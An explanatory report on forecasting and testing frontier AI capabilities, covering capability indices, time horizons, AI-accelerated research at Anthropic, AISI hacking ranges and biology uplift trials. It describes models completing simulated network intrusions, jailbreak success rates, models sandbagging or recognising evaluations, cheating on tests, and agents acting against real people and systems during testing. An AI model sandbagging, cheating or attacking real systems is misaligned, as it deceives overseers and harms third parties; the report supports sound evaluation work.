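Each benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models score close to zero on it, later ones score close to the maximum, and neither result helps much in comparing models. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method, item response theory, is one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability A, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s. In a simple version of the method, a computer then picks the values that best reproduce all the known scores through the formula:

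expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. The resulting estimates still have some error. In November 2025, for example, Epoch estimated the capability of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 152 to 158.

The formula also shows why models are harder to compare once a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that they score close to the highest possible mark. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. Models with abilities of 130 and 150 score 27% and 73%, so the difference between them is unmistakable. Models with abilities of 170 and 190 are just as far apart in ability, but they score 95% and 99%, and a few faulty questions could hide a gap that small.

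METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then run the model on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

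The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of the results for software tasks:

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figures may grow so fast partly because a small gain in accuracy on each step lets a model finish much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% it has an even chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the task. The tasks a model can finish reliably are much shorter. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 22 steps.

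METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. According to the post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, more recent models fit a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, a forecaster using the old rate would have expected about 5 hours by February 2026, and one using the new rate about 10. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

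Growth in the general index also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast as before, and connects it with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The old trend had therefore already failed once, two years before Mythos. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. A program can check whether an exploit works, but many steps in making a pathogen need a laboratory and days of waiting, so a software trend is a poor guide to them.

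Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Time horizons are hard to measure for the most capable models partly because distinguishing a 20-hour time horizon from a 60-hour one requires tasks that take a skilled person a week or more, and someone has to pay people to do them.

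### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

Once there is an index and a trend line, the size of a jump is a simple calculation:

months ahead of trend = (model's score − score on the trend line at that date) / monthly rise of the line

Suppose the trend line is at 150 on the day a model comes out and rises 1.5 points a month (these numbers are invented). A model that scores 160.5 is then 7 months ahead of the trend. If the line rose 2 points a month, the same score would put the model only about 5 months ahead. The choice of which older models to include can change the line's slope, so it affects the answer a good deal.

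Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies this calculation to hacking. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and drew a line through the models released since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Extrapolating the trend would have put a model this good at hacking in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic had one in April 2026, about seven months early. That is a long time for software companies that need to prepare, but the ability was coming anyway. Someone who argued in 2025 for faster repairs would have been right about the timing to within a year. Unless its rivals fell behind the trend, Anthropic could hardly have expected to hold back the ability for much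 longer than those seven months.

Epoch found two reasons why critics had wrongly said that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, which came out without a catastrophe. First, some testers had used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development, which was close to GPT-5.5. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute showed that the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Second, models already scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used for the comparison, and the gap showed up clearly only on newer, harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

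Estimating the highest achievable score on a benchmark takes some judgement. ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model passes each task by using the vulnerability to run code of its choosing. The benchmark's makers estimated that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch found similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

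The index is much weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about exploiting them, because most of its benchmarks test exploitation and Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Mythos's early users reported many more flaws than usual, but they also had a lot of money to spend on the search. Epoch therefore calls the jump in exploitation clear but leaves open the size of the jump in discovery. A lead of 7 months in hacking also doesn't imply the same lead in other fields. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who observed that Mythos was no better at biology than the model before it.

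Anthropic did its own trend analysis in the system card, the document it published with the model, using a private version of Epoch's index that included unpublished benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz, the older Claude models lie on a remarkably clear line and Mythos lies well above it. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its research, and concluded that it had not. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and attributed those advances to human researchers. Anthropic conceded that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public. The test also could not show whether Mythos itself speeds up research, because that effect would appear only in later models.

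Mowshowitz thinks most of the break has a simpler explanation. Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier models and came some time after the last of them. Larger models do better, so a trend line through the smaller ones should run below it. After allowing for size and time, Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend, but he adds that Anthropic's new ability to make good use of a model that size is itself a break. That seems right, and it limits how much the explanation helps a forecaster. Someone who knew in January that Anthropic was training a much larger model could have predicted a good part of the jump, but few people outside the company were in a position to know that.

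Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also cites, put Anthropic's figures on Epoch's public scale. Mythos was above the line for Claude models but not above the line for all companies, because Claude had long trailed OpenAI's models and had now narrowly passed them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this comparison means much. Mowshowitz accepts it but prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because whatever made the older models score badly should have affected Mythos too. The line for all companies is probably more useful for release decisions, because it shows the best model an attacker would have had. Epoch's cyber index, which includes other companies' models, still put Mythos well ahead in that one field.

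### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

A model above the trend line can mark either a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, or the start of a faster trend. These have very different consequences but look the same for a while. The table gives invented cases, measured in months ahead of the old trend.

| Case | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
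| One jump of 7 months, then the old speed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| No jump, but twice the old speed | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| A jump of 4 months, then 1.6 times the old speed | 7.6 | 11.2 | 18.4 |

An index with errors of several months is too imprecise to tell these apart after six months, even though the difference between them is very large after two years.

METR had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that growth on Anthropic's private index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration,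 and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, so that part of its later rise was catching up, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding covers only scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far those scores carry over to other work.

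The evidence for a steeper line rather than a single step comes largely from models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone would fit one step at Mythos with no change of speed afterwards. The internal models don't fit that pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points quite well. This combination is close to the last row of the table, and on present evidence it is at least as plausible as a clean doubling.

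Readers cannot check this estimate for themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The estimate deserves more trust than a company's own figure would, because METR took no payment and could disclose that there were redactions, but it is still one group's judgement.

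Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if AI's part in the research plausibly accounts for a substantial share of the doubling. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR's evaluators calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and the index's errors are too large to distinguish that from 2. However, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not yet".

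On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores come in after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will tighten its precautions after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic had admitted a week before that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after the fact. But the company has not disclosed which models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or by when, so nobody will be able to check later whether the forecast was right.

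### What a faster pace does to older forecasts

If METR's estimate of a 1.9 times speed-up is right, a forecaster who in October 2025 extended the old trend line for Anthropic's models by one year was 11 months late, because the models of October 2026 had reached the level the line predicted for about September 2027. The error is 6 or 22 months at the ends of the 95% interval, and about 5 months with the figure for all developers. Even the smallest of these errors is longer than the three-month head start for defenders in the examples above. People who knew the field well also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

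It is tempting to correct the error by doubling the slope and extending the line again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why that could be wrong in either direction. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
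2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers need to get 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9, times as much done.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the higher speed, so by now the figure may be nearer 10.

Anthropic's staff report working about 12 times as fast, which fits, though people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The second step is sensitive to the assumed exponent on researchers' work. If it is 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods 2.5 times as fast requires about 3.7 times the work instead of 6.

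Cotra's main conclusion is that better models will speed up research further, which will produce better models sooner, and that a naive extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year. The third step also allows a less dramatic outcome, in which progress slows as soon as the help from AI stops growing, if that help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, but the material that Anthropic withheld includes METR's evidence on bottlenecks.

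Older trends are therefore most useful now as a cautious estimate of the latest date an ability will arrive, assuming progress does not slow. If the old trend puts a dangerous capability eighteen months away, a regulator might reasonably prepare for it in nine. The same correction applies to proposals to cap models at a measured level of capability, because a company would reach each cap sooner than the old trend implies.

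Restricting release makes it harder for outsiders to predict capability and measure jumps. While a company withholds its best models, the public trend line lacks its newest points, which are the ones that would show a change in speed. METR could see the steeper slope because Anthropic let it look at the internal scores. Forecasters without that access were extending an outdated trend line.

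## Laboratory tests of hacking ability

Once a developer has trained a model, testers can measure its hacking ability instead of extrapolating. They connect it to computers they own, tell it to break in and see how far it gets. This is direct evidence about the model's ability, the first of the four claims in a prediction of danger. It doesn't show whether anyone will use the model that way, and it shows how the model fares against defences only if the testers built some.

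### Three kinds of test

The simplest design is a *capture-the-flag* puzzle. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system, and the model passes if it finds the text. Marking is automatic, with little room for dispute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has puzzles at four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". But even an expert puzzle tests one skill in isolation, and unlike a real attacker, the model can assume that a solution exists.

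Exploit-writing benchmarks use real software. The security company MindFort describes one of them, ExploitBench, as a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To succeed, the model has to make real versions of Chrome run code of its choosing. This is a good test of whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, but it doesn't test what the model would do inside a company's network.

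Simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. The model has to explore the network, break into one machine after another and recover when something fails. Failures are hard to interpret because, as the technology news site The Decoder notes, a model may lack hacking skill or may be unable to keep to a plan through such a long attack.

A model can do well on one test design and badly on another. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated network attack in government tests. But it achieved full control on none of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest models averaged 20. Even if Kimi K3 is harmless to Chrome, it could endanger a company with a badly configured network, because an attacker doesn't need a browser exploit to get through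 one.

### Mythos Preview on The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones divides an attack on a company network into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and an explicit instruction to attack. It writes commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. An attempt counts as a solution only if the model completes all 32 steps, but AISI also records how many it finished. The leading models got ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

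The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had deliberately built a route through the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

In early 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and no model completed an expert puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert puzzles 73% of the time. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but could not tell whether it would succeed against good defences.

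With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3. Those two results alone don't establish that Mythos was better. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial control network that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress. By then, the puzzles were little help in comparing the two models. On the expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in AISI's tests, according to gentic.news.

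### The Astra models on Zero Energy

AISI needed harder tests after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. It spent five months on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for malicious activity. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route through the network for attackers to find.

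The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research division's main administrator account, which would give it control of the division's Windows machines. AISI told the model only the objective.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts, which the table lists alongside the April results.

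| Model | Range | Complete solutions | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

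The conditions were again easier than those of a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and although the range had automatic protection, no person or AI responded to alarms. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields login secrets, was off for technical reasons. A router that AISI had misconfigured let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. The test therefore resembles an attack by someone who already has a foothold inside the network, so it is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from inside and outside separately.

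Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 74% under these conditions, at 95% confidence, so chance cannot explain these results. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, may exaggerate the improvement. A range with no planned route has no list of steps to score, so a model that almost succeeds can look much like one that gets nowhere. On The Last Ones, AISI could see that Opus 4.6 got halfway through. By making the test more realistic, AISI probably gave up some of the early warning that partial credit provides.

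### From test scores to a "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level of hacking ability in words, with no pass mark. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two descriptions. The first, given earlier, is that it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

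No benchmark measures either of these directly, so OpenAI has to judge whether its test results amount to one of them. After testing Astra for several days and consulting experts, it announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, it said the model met the Critical threshold. Alex Goryachev, who quotes the announcement, adds that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model, and had found two undocumented vulnerabilities. OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November.

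AISI says its Zero Energy results support the rating. They fit the second description well in that the models worked without help and devised their own attack. It is less clear that the target was well protected, because Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but had a misconfigured router and lacked Credential Guard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which had also tested the model, concludes that it could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but not attack "fully hardened targets" successfully. Irregular and AISI may have used different standards for what counts as well protected.

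The public evidence for the first description is weaker, because two new vulnerabilities fall far short of "many" critical systems. The Critical rating therefore depends a lot on what "hardened" means. The rating still seems reasonable, since a mistaken Critical rating would lead to some extra safeguards and inconvenience, while a mistaken lower rating could expose thousands of networks. AISI's support is also more credible than OpenAI's announcement, because AISI has no model to sell.

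### Showing a danger and ruling it out

One verified success shows that a model can do something. Failures only put a limit on how often it succeeds under the conditions of the test. If a model's chance of success is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible:

highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

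If a model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. After 100 failures with no successes, the upper limit falls to 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 299 attempts would come to about $50,000, which a government institute or a large developer can easily afford.

But the calculation applies only to that model, with those tools and that budget, on that network. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers in the range and never properly reached the industrial part, so AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range.

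Testers can rule out a danger more convincingly when a model fails a task much easier than the harm in question. A model that cannot solve beginner puzzles isn't going to take over a company's network, and that argument was good enough for the models of early 2024. It no longer works for frontier models, which pass the easy tests. Testers will therefore probably conclude "we cannot rule it out" for a growing number of models, some of which will be less dangerous than that finding suggests.

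### Why a score can be too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason that tests understate a model's hacking ability. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and it did not measure how much further a model could get with a skilled person steering it.

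Safety precautions can also lower a model's score. AISI used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls after agents used that access to act against real people and systems. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which was sensible but meant the models could not look anything up.

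GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark may understate its lead over other models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. If only about 65% of ExploitGym's tasks are possible, as Epoch AI estimated for its combined index, then 42.4% is about two thirds of the achievable score. The fall from 100% to 39.0% may mean that the original ExploitBench overstates how well Astra handles new flaws, because discussions of older flaws can end up in a model's training data, while discussions of recent ones probably haven't.

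Models that recognise a test are harder to correct for. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways such a model can appear less dangerous than it is. It can deliberately do worse on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or it can act safer and more cooperative than it would in ordinary use. Recognition has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

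The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model ever held back. It also comes from tests of conduct, where a model that suspects a test has an obvious way to look good. In hacking tests, sandbagging cannot produce a false success, so it casts no doubt on the Astra models' 23 solutions of Zero Energy, but it is one more reason to distrust a failure. A model can also seem more willing to attack than it is, if it goes along with an attack only because it believes the network is fake.

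### Why a score can be too high

The absence of defenders is probably the largest source of exaggeration in these tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack and stops the attack as soon as it notices anything. Then 19% (0.95^32) of the attacks that would otherwise succeed get through, whereas all of them would succeed on a test range without a security team.

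An attacker can reduce this risk by hiding better, but Irregular's tests suggest that models improved less at hiding than at other hacking skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. The danger to a company with a good security team may therefore have grown less in 2026 than the Zero Energy result implies. The result is a better guide for the many companies without such a team.

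Planted weaknesses have a similar effect. When AISI puts a route into a network, it guarantees that a competent attacker can get through, which isn't guaranteed in a real network. This objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, which is the main reason its result is more worrying than the earlier ones. Zero Energy's result could still overstate or understate the models' ability, because the network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

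A model can also raise its score by cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the amount detected as a minimum.

Switching off the safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do and to estimate what someone who stole the weights could do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the released version. OpenAI reports that in its tests of hacking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got past the model's own refusals, and the public will send far more requests than OpenAI could test.

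### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A safety test might use a thousand questions, while popular models answer billions a day. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a thousand-question test has about a 0.1% chance of detecting it. In use, the model would give such help about a thousand times for every billion requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks before release. A model's answers vary, so even a question it nearly always refuses has some small chance of getting a harmful answer. The method uses those chances, and can therefore learn something from a test in which the model never misbehaved:

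1. Take a sample of questions of the kind that users might ask, such as attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. Measure each question's chance of getting the harmful answer. Testers can ask it many times, or they can calculate the chance of one exact answer from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. The calculation works even for chances far below one in a million.
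3. Convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten, relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a question is (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
5. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

Jones and colleagues fit only the extreme values because much of the risk comes from the few most effective questions, and a typical question is a poor guide to those. There is also a mathematical reason. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three known shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line in step 4 is straight. In terms of the original chances, if p(n) is the chance for the most effective of n questions, then:

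−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

The ten highest scores determine c and k. Suppose the most effective question in 100 has a one in 100 million (10^(−8)) chance of getting the harmful answer, and the most effective in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. The exponent halved when the number of questions rose tenfold, and under the formula it will halve again with each further tenfold rise.

| Number of questions | Chance for the most effective question | Source |
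|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If this pattern held exactly, a tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would have about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while users who asked 100,000 would have about a 44% chance.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against real samples of up to 90,000 questions, mostly about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 questions, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is rough, but accurate enough to distinguish a chance of one in 100 from one in 100 million. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the risk is much more dangerous than overestimating it. Across all their settings,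 the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a curve fitted to the whole sample.

The method suits questions that a model can answer in one reply, because a tester can measure thousands of them cheaply. Each run on Zero Energy took many hours and usually cost over a hundred dollars, so nobody is likely to collect enough runs to fit the extremes. The forecasts depend on only ten values, which might change a lot with a different sample. Jones and colleagues never tested the forecasts on a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the sample. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Attackers change their questions when a model refuses, so the true risk from deliberate misuse could be well above the forecast.

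## Trials of whether models help people cause biological harm

Researchers use trials with volunteers to measure how much a model helps people cause biological harm (called "uplift"), because a person still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability without volunteers, because it can break into a network by itself.

### How an uplift trial works

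The organisers first choose a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, such as growing ordinary laboratory cells or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. They then randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use the model or a control group that has only ordinary internet tools. If people chose their own group, the best informed might all choose the model, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's effect. Experts then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

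Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as a ratio:

U = average score with the model / average score without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite even if only one person with the model succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model makes something possible that wasn't before, though in a small trial it may just mean that one volunteer was talented. They also recommend testing the model alone, to find out whether people improve on its answers or just pass them on.

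Many of the published trials are small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model raises the true success rate from 20% to 50%, and the trial has ten people in each group. Typically, two people would succeed without the model and five with it. A gap that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the model had no effect, so the organisers couldn't rule out chance. The trial has only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, meaning one that would appear less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. With fifty people in each group, it would have about a 90% chance.

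Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect in these trials is worse than raising a false alarm, the error researchers usually take most care to avoid. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. A result of "no significant difference" is evidence of safety only if the organisers can also show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set beforehand.

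### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

Participants in the early trials did only written work. In a 2024 study by RAND, a US research institute, 15 teams planned biological attacks. In OpenAI's study of the same year, 100 people did research tasks related to creating a biological threat. A survey of public trials by Vaccaro and colleagues gives ratios of 0.94 for the RAND study and 1.15 for OpenAI's, neither significantly different from 1. The RAND study had only four to six teams in each group, so it could have missed a substantial effect. The models in both studies are long obsolete. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

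In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Opus 4 that found a much larger effect. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Opus 4. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

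Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, meaning that participants who used it averaged 2.53 times the control group's score of 25%. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of about 2.9, and the average of a group this small can easily be off by three points. Even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4, so the trial could show that a model's risk was acceptable or be inconclusive, but it could hardly show that the added risk was significant.

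The measured uplift also depends on the marking scheme. Anthropic first reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated the scheme.

Few developers ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it compared, though OpenAI had run an earlier study.

### A trial in a real laboratory

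By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As METR (2026) explains, this left open whether a novice could use a model to do practical work they couldn't otherwise do. The research group Active Site tested this directly in summer 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of its kind. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no methods. About half had only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who checked the samples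 didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The top row was the main measure, but it had only nine successes in total, too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold uplift is therefore very unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible.

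People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people repeatedly and are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. They still point to a modest benefit, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the trial similarly.

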